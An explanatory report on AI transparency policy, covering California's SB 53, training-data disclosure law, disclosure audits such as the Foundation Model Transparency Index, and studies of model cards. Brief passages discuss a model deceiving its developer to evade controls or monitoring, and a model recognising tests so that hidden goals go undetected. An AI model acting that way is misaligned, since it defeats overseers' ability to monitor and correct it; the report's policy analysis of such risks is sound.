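California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, the year before. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and as using transparency to achieve safety and accountability.

The law applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations, including those used for later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A supercomputer doing a billion billion calculations per second would need more than three years to do that many. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including the revenue of affiliated companies.

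Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report contains seven basic items, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A smaller developer could probably fit these on one page without including any test results. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A company can include all of this in a system card.

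"Catastrophic risk" here covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. A large developer does not have to report a model's error rates for different groups of people, which were the main focus of the original model card.

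Large developers must also publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce these risks. They must review it at least once a year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. The framework must cover ten topics, but companies set their own danger thresholds. Compliance depends on whether a company follows the thresholds it set, so a company with strict thresholds may face a penalty for conduct that lenient ones would allow.

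Other information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers also send summaries of the risks from using their models internally to the office, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request, but from 2027 the office will publish an annual overview of incidents with the names removed.

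The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable mistakes made in good faith. It protects employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 does mention a model's internals, since it defines "model weight" as a number that helps determine how inputs become outputs. But it uses the term only in connection with security. Companies must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering, and must report unauthorised access that leads to death or injury.

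One type of incident comes closer to the concerns of interpretability researchers. A company must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This applies even if nobody was hurt. Interpretability tools might help a company notice the deception, but the law doesn't require companies to use them.

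Another Californian law, AB 2013, concerns training data. According to CalMatters' summary, developers of generative AI released since 2022 had until 1 January 2026 to post documentation of that data on their websites, and must do so again before a new release or substantial modification. The law lists twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. This documentation resembles a short datasheet and does not cover what the model learned from the data.

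New York and Illinois have since adopted frameworks similar to SB 53. No general federal law requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour, as the broadcaster CNA explained in September 2026. Listed companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and other laws cover leaks of personal data. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in its own tests, before anyone is harmed, may have no clear federal duty to tell the public.

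The White House has relied on voluntary commitments instead. Companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and in early December the White House announced that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These measures would let selected people check a company's work, which could be valuable even if the public learns little from it.

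### Can explanation become an excuse for secrecy?

Some legal scholars fear that explanation will replace disclosure. Publishing a neural network's code and weights would not let most people understand it, so policymakers turn to explanations, which are easier to follow. But the company usually produces the explanation, so it decides what people see. It can then claim to be transparent while keeping its model, data and code secret.

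The technical part of this argument is fairly strong. Many explanation tools use a second, simpler model that imitates the original. In practice the imitation is approximate, since a company with a perfect one could discard the original and use the simple model instead. The simpler model may give weight to factors that the original hardly used. Different tools can also produce different reasons for the same decision, so a company can choose the most flattering. Researchers have shown that a company could deliberately build explanations that hide a model's bias from an auditor.

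The institutional part concerns who can find and report faults. Under the AI Act, authorities can in some circumstances examine training data and source code, but they must keep what they learn confidential. Journalists, academics and campaign groups often discover faults first, but they get much less access. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities' risk model disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and families who challenged the results were told that officials could not see the algorithm's inputs. An explanation from the authority that had wrongly accused them would have been a poor substitute for an independent examination of the system.

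An expert acting for a group of applicants might learn a lot from raw files, and the applicants would benefit indirectly, even if defenders of explanations are right that the files are useless to most applicants on their own.

This argument depends on separating explanation from disclosure, because the fear that one will replace the other makes no sense if they are the same thing. These scholars define "disclosure" somewhat more narrowly than most people do, as direct access to original material such as code, datasets or the model itself. They treat any account that a company selects and words as explanation. Most people would call a model card disclosure, but under this definition it would count as explanation because the company controls what it says.

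The stricter standard helps readers judge evidence, since original material is easier to check than a summary, but it is less useful as a definition of disclosure. A published test result can be important even if the company chose the wording, and rejecting all information that passed through the company would leave outsiders with very little. It is better to ask which parts someone else can check.

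### Trade secrets

Companies often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and the laws give them considerable protection. In the EU, developers must give information to firms that build on their models, but developers keep their rights over confidential business information. Authorities must also protect any trade secrets they receive. California lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

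To protect secrets, the EU gives fairly detailed information to a small group of officials and keeps most of it from the public, while California requires publication but lets the company black out parts of the document. The company must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. Readers in California can therefore see that something is missing, whereas the public in the EU may not know what the documentation contained.

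The strength of the objection depends on the information. A competitor could learn something from the exact mix of training data or an unusual architecture. It would gain much less from learning that a hiring tool makes more mistakes with older applicants, though disclosing this might lose the company customers. Information is not a trade secret just because it is embarrassing, but outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or spares the company embarrassment.

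Companies also argue that people could game a system if they knew how it worked, as defenders of SCHUFA's secret formula did. Sometimes this would be harmless or even good, since a person who pays off an overdraft to get a better credit score becomes a safer borrower. People also can't change some factors, such as past defaults, even if they know the formula. Gaming is a greater problem when a system relies on weak clues, for example when a benefits office treats low water use as a sign that someone doesn't live at the address they gave. Anyone who knew this could use more water to avoid suspicion, but low water use may be a poor basis for accusing people of fraud.

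None of these objections applies to an explanation that nobody has discovered. If a company says it "cannot" explain a decision, legislators should find out whether it doesn't know the explanation or wants to keep it secret, because a disclosure duty would help only in the second case.

### Disclosure as a way to promote interpretability

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, linked the two meanings in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that people should understand how AI models work before the models become extremely powerful, and that research on this needed to speed up. One of his proposals was a light rule requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which ones were taking the problem seriously.

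The proposal makes sense only if disclosure and interpretability are different. Disclosure is the policy, and better understanding of models is one of the results Amodei hoped for.

Whether the rule would work is less clear. A company that had to publish "we did not examine the model's internals" might feel some pressure to start. But it could instead run one cheap, impressive-looking experiment and describe it at length, and most readers would struggle to tell this from serious work. The effect probably depends on whether customers, investors or regulators reward the better research. SB 53 does not test Amodei's idea, because interpretability is not among the ten topics in its safety framework, and companies can choose whether to mention such research.

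About three months later, Anthropic published *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, which uses "transparency" to mean disclosure. It proposed that the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and system cards, and that the law forbid them to lie about whether they follow those frameworks. SB 53 later included similar duties. Anthropic already published such documents, so the proposal would have burdened it less than some of its competitors, but this doesn't make the proposal wrong.

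Anthropic's case for disclosure does not depend on progress in interpretability, so distinguishing the two meanings of transparency is mainly useful for answering critics who say nobody can make a neural network transparent.

### Trust, but verify

A third argument for disclosure is that governments need evidence before they can regulate well. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may be bad ones, but that waiting may leave people exposed to serious dangers. It presents SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because the law makes companies disclose how they manage risks, which gives lawmakers better information for later rules.

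"Trust" means letting companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices, and "verify" means having public bodies check the companies' claims. The report acknowledges that SB 53 is only a first step and that California will need to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

So far the law relies more on trust than on verification. Officials receive incident reports, and the attorney general can sue over false statements. But SB 53 does not require an independent audit or give officials a general power to inspect a company's models. A large developer must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but the law allows it to report that they took no part. Proving that a statement was false requires evidence from another source, perhaps an employee, an outside test or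 an accident.

Most of this argument does not require knowing what happens inside a model. Suppose a company reports that its model gave no useful help with a biological weapon in 200 test conversations. An auditor could check the records, repeat the conversations and look for easier ways to get the dangerous information without interpretability tools. The auditor could also confirm that the company followed its own rules before release.

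The difference between the two meanings matters more when the company makes a claim about the model's intentions. If the company reports that the model has no hidden goals, an auditor who checks its records can confirm only that it ran the tests it described. Repeating the tests may not settle the question, because a model that recognises them could pass again. To verify the claim, the auditor would need better behavioural tests, access to the model's internals, or probably both. Even if a law guaranteed that access, the auditor might find things that no one knows how to interpret.

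## Audits of what AI developers disclose

The transparency laws mostly rely on companies to describe themselves correctly. Outsiders can still check what a company publishes against a list of what it should contain. These disclosure audits are weaker than financial audits because the researchers see only what the company has published or agreed to send them, while an accountant can inspect a company's books.

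### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The best-known disclosure audit is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford and several other universities published in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), divided transparency into 100 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company one point for each indicator it met.

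In the 2025 edition by Wan and colleagues, each indicator has a name, a short definition, notes on what counts as an answer, and an example of a good one. The indicator "Crawling", for instance, covers the name of the developer's web crawler and how website owners can opt out. Anthropic's recent system cards would probably earn this point. For "Model cost", the developer must state how much it spent on building the model, which only IBM and Writer did.

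The indicators fall into three domains, which follow a model from its ingredients to its use.

| Domain | Indicators in 2025 | What they cover | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Training data, the people who produce it, computing power, energy, cost | 9.2 | 0 and 34 |
| Model | 30 | Basic properties, access, abilities, risks, safeguards, release | 13.8 | 5 and 28 |
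| Downstream | 36 | Numbers of users, rules of use, monitoring, accountability | 17.8 | 7 and 33 |

All indicators have equal weight, so a company gains as much by publishing an organisation chart as by publishing the results of its risk tests.

For the 2025 edition, two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. This is good agreement, although two people awarding points at random, at the same overall rate, would agree on about half.

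The companies could then respond, and on average they clarified or corrected their answers on 18.9 indicators. Mostly as a result, their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. That increase is almost a quarter of the final average score, so the score partly measures how much effort a company puts into dealing with the Index.

A company can also earn points by admitting that it does not do something. Under the original rules, a company could get the point for describing its safeguards by stating that it had none. This makes sense in a measure of disclosure, since a buyer would want to know that there were no safeguards. In 2025, the team also gave points to companies that did not have certain information, such as their energy use figures, if they named the supplier that did.

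### What companies publish and what they withhold

The 13 companies in the 2025 edition averaged 40.69 points.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
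| DeepSeek | – | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | – | 14 | Index team |

(The paper gives two different 2025 scores for Anthropic and for Meta. The ones above fit the published average.)

Companies disclosed least about how they made their models. Midjourney and Mistral scored none of the 34 points in the upstream domain, while IBM earned all of them. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that some companies see their computing power as a competitive advantage. The developers whose models are thought to need the most computing power disclosed the least about it. But lawsuits and competition don't explain the whole gap between IBM and the others, so much of it probably comes from the companies'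 own choices.

Anthropic scored only 3 of the 34 upstream points, which fits how little its long system cards contain about training.

Twelve of the 13 companies published test results on what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let others repeat the tests. None disclosed how much of the test material was also in the training data. This makes all the published results harder to trust, because a model that has already seen the questions may score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

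Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model's risks before release and published the results at release. Good test results help a company sell its product, but a published list of the product's dangers may help someone sue the company.

Some companies openly refuse to answer. Anthropic told the team that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary. Google acknowledged that it did not publish the information for 30, and sometimes gave specific reasons. For example, it argued that an exact figure for training computation, combined with other facts, could help competitors work out its methods. These refusals earn no points, but they are more informative than silence because they show that the company chose not to answer.

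IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the Index's history. The Stanford institutes that run the Index have partnerships with IBM and Google, but the team says these partnerships did not affect the scoring.

### Why the fall from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret

The average score rose from 37 in the 2023 edition to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Changes in method explain much of both the rise and the fall.

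For the 2023 index, the team searched the web for public information about ten developers. For the next edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same 100 indicators but asked developers to write their own reports, which could include previously undisclosed information. This new information added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of the rise since 2023. AI21 Labs went from 25 to 75 points with the same model, Jurassic-2, because it disclosed more about it.

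Some of the new information was also fairly easy to give. Scores on the treatment of data workers rose largely because several developers stated that they used none from outside their own organisation.

The 2025 results then appeared to show a sharp drop in transparency, and the team announced them under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, cites the falling averages and suggests that companies may be releasing models faster than they can document them. That may be true, but the averages are weak evidence for it because three things changed at once.

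The most obvious change is in the indicators. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, while 55 were new and the team adapted the other 36 from older ones. Many also became stricter. A developer could previously earn a point with a vague list of abilities, such as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose points.

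The set of companies assessed also changed. Five developers dropped out after 2024, including the group behind the coding model StarCoder, which had the top score of 85. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney joined, and all four scored below average.

Six companies did not write reports in 2025, so Wan and colleagues compiled reports for them from public sources. These six averaged 25 points, compared with 54 for the seven that wrote their own. A company's own report can reveal unpublished facts that outsiders can't, but companies that refuse to write one may also be more secretive in general. To test this, the researchers looked at six indicators that depend on something necessarily public, such as downloadable weights. The companies that wrote reports still scored higher, with 4.6 points against 3.5, but the gap was much smaller.

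The published scores allow a fairer comparison, which gives these group averages:

| Group | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All developers scored that year | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 |
| The seven of those nine that wrote their own reports both times | 56 | 54 |
| The five that left after 2024 | 63 | – |
| The four that joined in 2025 | – | 22 |

Among the same nine companies, the average score fell 6 points instead of 17, and among those that also wrote their own reports it barely fell. Large gains by IBM and Writer raised the nine-company average, but the other seven companies scored lower, and the median of the nine fell from 55 to 41.

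The best evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, and AI21 Labs said that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues do not count such reversals across all nine unchanged indicators, so these examples do not show how common they are.

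Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

There does not seem to be a 2026 edition yet. The 2026 paper by Wan and colleagues is the journal version of the 2025 edition. The next edition may show whether EU law has had an effect, because the team matched some of its indicators to the EU's template for public summaries of training data.

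### Is there anything about interpretability in the Index?

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* of 2023 deliberately includes hardly anything on efforts to make AI more explainable or interpretable. A footnote notes that people sometimes also use "transparency" for such efforts, and adds that this "is not the subject of our work".

One of the 2023 indicators gave a point for a rigorous evaluation of the model's trustworthiness. The notes listed interpretability and explainability as possible topics, but also others such as reliability, so a developer could earn the point without looking inside the model.

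In 2025 the team merged the trustworthiness indicators into those on risk. None of the 100 new names or one-sentence definitions mentions interpretability or explanations of a model's outputs. These are the indicators that come closest:

| Indicator | What earns the point | Why it falls short of explaining the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper model properties | A detailed description of the architecture | It covers the general structure, not what training put into it |
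| Open weights | Anyone can download the parameters | Researchers still have to work out what they do |
| Intermediate tokens | Users can see the text a model writes before its answer | The text may leave out or misstate what led to the answer |

The Index has no obvious place for a complete explanation of how a model produces its answers. A company that published one would have made a major advance in AI research, but it might get only a point or two, for evaluating risks. Another company could score 95 without understanding its model any better than its competitors do.

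The team set out to measure what companies disclose and said so, so the focus on disclosure isn't a flaw. It becomes a problem only if readers take "transparency" in the title to mean that people can see how the models work. Wan and colleagues' wording could occasionally encourage this reading. They complain that some documentation gives a model's types of input and output but leaves the rest a "blackbox". By "the rest" they mean facts such as the model's size and architecture, which the company already knows and could publish.

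### What model cards on Hugging Face contain

The Index covers a small number of large companies. Most model cards describe much less famous models on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share a model. Researchers have counted what these cards include.

The largest count is now mainly of historical interest. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. The section on training had content in 74.3% of the cards, but the section on limitations had content in only 17.4% and the one on evaluation in 15.4%. So about five in six cards did not use the section where a reader would look for the model's weaknesses, which was the main thing that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted cards to reveal. (Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment on what happens when a model gets a better card.)

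*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reports a newer but much smaller count. The researchers chose 100 Hugging Face cards for different kinds of models and checked them for 11 categories of information, marking each as detailed, only mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation measures. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, though often superficially.

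Interpretability received the least coverage, with fewer than 20 of the cards discussing it in detail and more than 80 not mentioning it. The original model card did not require anything on the subject, and many developers probably had nothing to report, so the omissions don't necessarily mean that they neglected their documentation. The team also reviewed documents from five leading companies, and mentioned interpretability studies only when describing Anthropic's.

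Model cards may well have improved, but the two counts for evaluation, 15% of cards and then over 90% three years later, can't be used to measure by how much. Liang and colleagues checked whether a section of the card had any content, while Mamirov and colleagues looked for a type of information under any heading. The 100 cards that Mamirov and colleagues studied were also a varied selection, not a random sample.

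Developers use different headings for the same information, so a program that looks for a section called "Limitations" will miss one called "Known issues". Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documents they studied, including 97 for information about how to use a model and 8 for its licence.

*ES-Trace*, from October 2026, found that technical papers often disclose more than model cards do. An audit of model cards alone may therefore count information as missing when the developer has published it elsewhere. That is unfair to the developer, but it accurately describes what a busy reader learns from the card.

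### Why audits can disagree about the same company

Mamirov and colleagues also built an automatic audit. Their program searches the web for documents about a model, and three language models then vote on whether each item is detailed, mentioned or absent. It scored 50 models for less than $3 in total. Several large developers, including xAI, reached about 80%, but in the Index xAI got 14 points out of 100 and shared last place.

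The two audits did not necessarily look at the same xAI model. The Index scored Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues had reviewed the documents for the later Grok 4.1. The audits also used very different lists. The Atlas gives 45% of its points to dangerous uses and safety tests, and the Grok 4.1 documents concentrate on those subjects. A developer that published nothing about its data, hardware, software or energy use could still score 80 in the Atlas, while one that disclosed nothing in the Index's whole upstream domain would lose 34 points.

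Interpretability was one of the 11 categories in the count of model cards, but it is not in the Atlas's scoring scheme. The category that was missing most often therefore has no effect on any company's score. (The paper says that the scheme has 23 items, but the table lists 36.)

The scoring methods may matter as well. Wan and colleagues tested an AI agent on the six companies that had not written reports, and compared its findings with their own. On average, the agent found additional information for 13 indicators per company and missed information for 8. It was useful as an assistant, but it also returned material that only seemed relevant, and it often took an expert to tell the difference. In the Atlas, language models make this judgment by vote. The Atlas program was validated by running it on several types of model, which shows that it works on different documents but not that its scores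 are right. Its 80% score for xAI may therefore be too high.

xAI's transparency score depends on what the auditors consider important, so neither score is the "true" one. Someone worried about cyberattacks may reasonably prefer the Atlas's weighting, while a novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her books will learn more from the Index.

### What a checklist can and cannot show

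A checklist makes omissions easier to see. Someone reading a single system card may not notice that it leaves out the overlap between training and test data, but a checklist applied to 13 companies shows that none of them discloses this. Checklists also make companies easier to compare, and employees who want their company to publish more can use them to ask for specific items.

A checklist score doesn't measure whether the published information is true. The Claude Opus 4.5 system card originally contained a false statement about training on puzzles, and a scorer with a checklist would have marked that item as present. Correcting the statement made the card much more accurate but wouldn't have changed the score.

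The usefulness of information is also hard to establish with a checklist. For the indicator on risk evaluation, IBM reported seven results, such as 0.85 for explicit content and 0.81 for leaks of personal data (higher is better). The passage Wan and colleagues quote is about Granite 3.0, but they scored Granite 3.3. IBM may have had good reasons to expect similar results, and the rest of its report may cover the newer version. Still, a customer would want to know whether the numbers apply to the model on sale, and what 0.81 means in practice.

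Companies can also tailor their answers to the list. From 2025, the team gave them examples of good answers, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of those examples. This makes the reports easier to compare, as intended, but a high score then partly reflects skill at filling in the form. The 2023 edition had already warned of this, citing Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

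In 2024 each company chose which of its models would be assessed as its flagship, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that a company might have picked the one it had documented best. They also describe their scoring as generous because they usually rounded half-points up.

Some indicators are easier to check than others, but audits currently give as much credit for a claim that nobody can check as for one that anyone can. Anyone can confirm that a company has released its model's weights, and if the company publishes the code and prompts for a test, other researchers can rerun the test and may find a mistake. If audits counted these items more heavily, their scores would better reflect how much of the information outsiders can verify.

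Audits of disclosure do not measure whether a developer understands its model. A developer could deserve full marks for honestly disclosing that it does not know why its model behaves in a certain way.

### Are model cards enough for the organisations that use a model?

A 2026 position paper concludes that model cards are insufficient for downstream governance, roughly the oversight of a model after it leaves its developer. The audits give this view some support. If a hospital wants to adapt a model to summarise patient records, the card may omit the model's limits. Even a complete card describes the model before the hospital changed it, so it can't show how well the adapted version summarises that hospital's records.

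Defenders of model cards can answer that nobody promised the cards would be enough, since Mitchell and colleagues also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing. Defenders can also say that an empty section is the developer's fault and doesn't show that the format is badly designed.

This second answer is weaker than it looks, because a voluntary form is useful only if developers fill it in. Mamirov and colleagues list several reasons why they often don't: good documentation takes time and may reveal secrets, the facts are scattered among teams, there are too many competing formats, and hardly anyone checks the result. A better template would help with the competing formats but do little about the other problems.

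Pressure from customers may do more to increase disclosure. In the 2025 Index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, while those that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Four companies is a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. But the explanation is plausible, since business customers have more reason to ask questions. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part in the 2024 Index because customers had asked about transparency. Others said they gave their customers much more information than they could publish, so public documents may understate what a large buyer can learn.

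Small buyers and public bodies may lack that bargaining power, and they could benefit most from a shared list. *MÖVE* checks the documentation of language models against requirements from the EU's Code of Practice, to help German authorities choose between models. It argues that poor documentation shifts the work of assessing a model's risks from the developer to the institution that adopts the model. A city government could make complete documentation a condition of its contract, and would then probably get answers that aren't available on Hugging Face. It would still have to test the model on its own tasks to check whether those answers are right.

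## Experiments and interviews on whether documentation changes what people know or do

An audit can show whether a model card has a limitations section, but not whether anyone reads it or behaves differently afterwards. Only a few studies have looked at the people who write and read these documents. The experiments date from 2023 or earlier, when a typical card covered a small model with one task, so they are a weak guide to how people use today's long system cards. Two studies from 2026 cover chatbots and AI agents, but they collected people's views and did not test what anyone learned from a document.

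### Do better model cards bring more downloads?

In October 2022, fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had a card, but those models received 90.5% of the downloads. This doesn't prove that cards attract users, because developers may put more effort into documenting models that are already popular. To test whether cards attract users, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, wrote cards for models that lacked them.

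They chose 42 fairly popular models whose card was missing or had at most 100 words. A team member employed by Hugging Face wrote a new card for each model. The cards had about 600 words and took 40 minutes each on average. The team uploaded them in two batches, a week apart, and left the cards of 92 similar models, picked at random, unchanged.

The team then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, using a method called difference-in-differences:

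effect = change for models with new cards − change for models without them

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the growth of the website, but not events that affected only one group, such as a popular tutorial that used one of the 42 models. The team also divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average, so that one very popular model would not dominate the results.

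| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Week of upload | 7 November 2022 | 14 November 2022 |
| Models with new cards | 26 | 16 |
| Their change in downloads | +2.2% (95% interval −1.5% to +5.9%) | +29.0% (95% interval +10.6% to +47.5%) |
| Change for models without new cards | +2.4% (95% interval +0.5% to +4.4%) | Not significant |
| Difference between the groups | −0.2 percentage points | Significant (p = 0.01) |

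The first batch therefore shows no effect, and the second shows a large but very uncertain one. Liang and colleagues suggest that the American Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving (24 November) fell within three weeks of both uploads, and the models without new cards went through the same holiday. The second batch had only 16 models, so a few that became popular for other reasons could have raised the average a lot. Liang and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and call for larger randomised studies.

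Even if the increase in downloads were certain, it would not show that anyone understood the models better. People may download a model because its page looks well maintained, without reading past the first paragraph. Downloads also don't measure safer use, and may even fall when documentation works. For example, a clinic might decide against using a medical model because its card warns that it is unsuitable for diagnosis.

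### Do datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems?

An experiment on datasheets comes closer to measuring what readers learn. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, a doctoral dissertation, gave machine-learning engineers a problem to solve and a sample of unfamiliar training data for facial recognition. Some of them also got a datasheet with the seven groups of questions that Gebru and colleagues had proposed. The engineers said what they were thinking as they worked, which let Boyd track when they raised ethical issues. (A paper on the experiment followed in 2021.)

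Engineers with a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than those without one. They also relied on it heavily to try to understand an issue in more detail. Boyd distinguishes noticing a problem and working out its details from deciding what to do about it. The main findings concern the first two steps, so they don't show that datasheets lead engineers to make better decisions.

Some of the effect may be almost automatic. A datasheet asks whether the people in the data gave their consent, so an engineer who reads it aloud or comments on it has already raised an ethical issue. But datasheets are largely supposed to work this way. Someone looking only at rows of face images could easily forget to ask about consent, and couldn't find the answer in the images.

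The result is good evidence that documentation can change what a reader notices. But the engineers learned about a dataset, and they could have learned all of it without knowing how a trained model computes its output.

### Why writers leave things out

Documentation can help readers only if someone writes it, and writing it is harder than it looks. IBM researchers Hind, Houde and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* while developing the company's FactSheet format. They interviewed six data scientists, three of them from outside IBM. They then showed nine IBM developers a sample FactSheet with 39 questions and asked them to write one for their own model. Six of the nine later tried a version with ten questions.

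Everyone except the most senior interviewee, who already had settled habits, thought FactSheets were valuable. But the developers found even the short version difficult and slow to fill in. Some had forgotten what they had done. In one case, it took several hours over two days to reconstruct how a data scientist had transformed a table of only 1,000 rows, even though that person was available to help.

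Other gaps arose because developers did not recognise a problem. Most marked the question about bias "not applicable", even when further questioning showed that bias was possible. A reader of the finished form might have assumed that someone had checked for bias. Developers also struggled to guess what readers needed to know, and because they knew their models well, they left out things that a newcomer would have found useful.

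The longer version of the form included a question about whether the outputs were "explainable and/or interpretable", and the shorter version included one about whether users could get an explanation of the model's decisions. A developer could truthfully answer "no" to either question and still complete the form. Hind and colleagues did not test whether people who read the FactSheets understood the models better.

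In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues describe DocML, a tool they built to make model cards easier to write. It displays the card's sections beside the code while a data scientist works, explains each section, links to good examples, and points out empty sections when the data scientist exports the card. It also links parts of the card to the code they describe.

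The team randomly divided 16 data scientists into two groups of eight, one with the tool and one without. Everyone learned about model cards beforehand. They received an incomplete card with three errors they weren't told about, and had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks. In the first, they chose between two models and completed the documentation. In the second, they built a new model and updated the card.

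| | With DocML | Without DocML |
|---|---|---|
| People who added something about ethics | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Errors fixed, out of a possible 24 | 9 | 10 |

The ethics result looks promising, but a technical fault kept one of the three people from using DocML until the end of the second task, so the tool may not have prompted that person's addition. The sample is also tiny. If three of the 16 people were going to write about ethics anyway, random assignment would have put all three in the same group one time in five.

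DocML made the relevant code easier to find but did not help people correct the existing card. Most of its users kept their notes and the card consistent, while most people without it did not. Bhat and colleagues also found that the group without DocML wrote mainly about the model's performance, despite having just heard about model cards. Under time pressure, knowing that a card should cover ethics apparently did not lead anyone to write about it.

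### Can people without training understand a model card?

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) showed a model card to people who might need it. They first asked ten experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, who all doubted that an analyst without special training would understand a standard card or know how to act on it. The experts complained about jargon and too much text, and some wanted a simple statement of what the model was for.

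The team then recruited 20 analysts who used machine-learning models at work but had no degree-level training in the subject. Each explored a real card from Hugging Face for a model that labels the sentiment of a sentence as positive or negative. Almost half could not correctly say what the model did. Four thought it sorted text in some general way, and one mistook the dataset for the model. Three who answered correctly were unsure.

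Part of the trouble was that the model was adapted from an earlier one, and the information was spread over two cards. This is still common, since many developers build on other people's models. The study is old and covers only one model, but it shows that a card can contain the right information without readers learning it.

Next, the analysts saw an interactive card the team had designed. They could type in their own sentences, see how the model labelled them, and compare its accuracy for different groups of people. Of the 20 analysts, 18 found this card easier to read and understand. However, everyone saw it second, after a demonstration and after spending time on the standard card, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A fairer test would have shown half the analysts the interactive card first.

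The sections on risk worked less well. Only four analysts said the ready-made examples on sensitive subjects could stimulate discussion, and one asked how anyone could know which uses were unintended. Another read "bias" as a technical term unrelated to discrimination.

Crisan and colleagues also use "interpretability" loosely. One of their main themes, "understandability and interpretability", mostly concerns whether people could make sense of the card. People can learn a lot about a model's behaviour by typing in sentences, for example that it mislabels sarcasm, but this doesn't reveal the computation behind the label. Someone searching for research on the internals of language models could easily mistake this paper for an example of it.

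### What users, builders and policymakers want

Most ordinary users of AI haven't heard of the documents that come with the models. In a survey by Smith and colleagues, which ran from October 2025 to April 2026, 32% of ordinary users knew of model cards and 29% knew of system cards or had used them. Among people who build AI products, the figures were 76% and 73%, and policymakers' figures were nearly as high. Ordinary users who knew about system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders.

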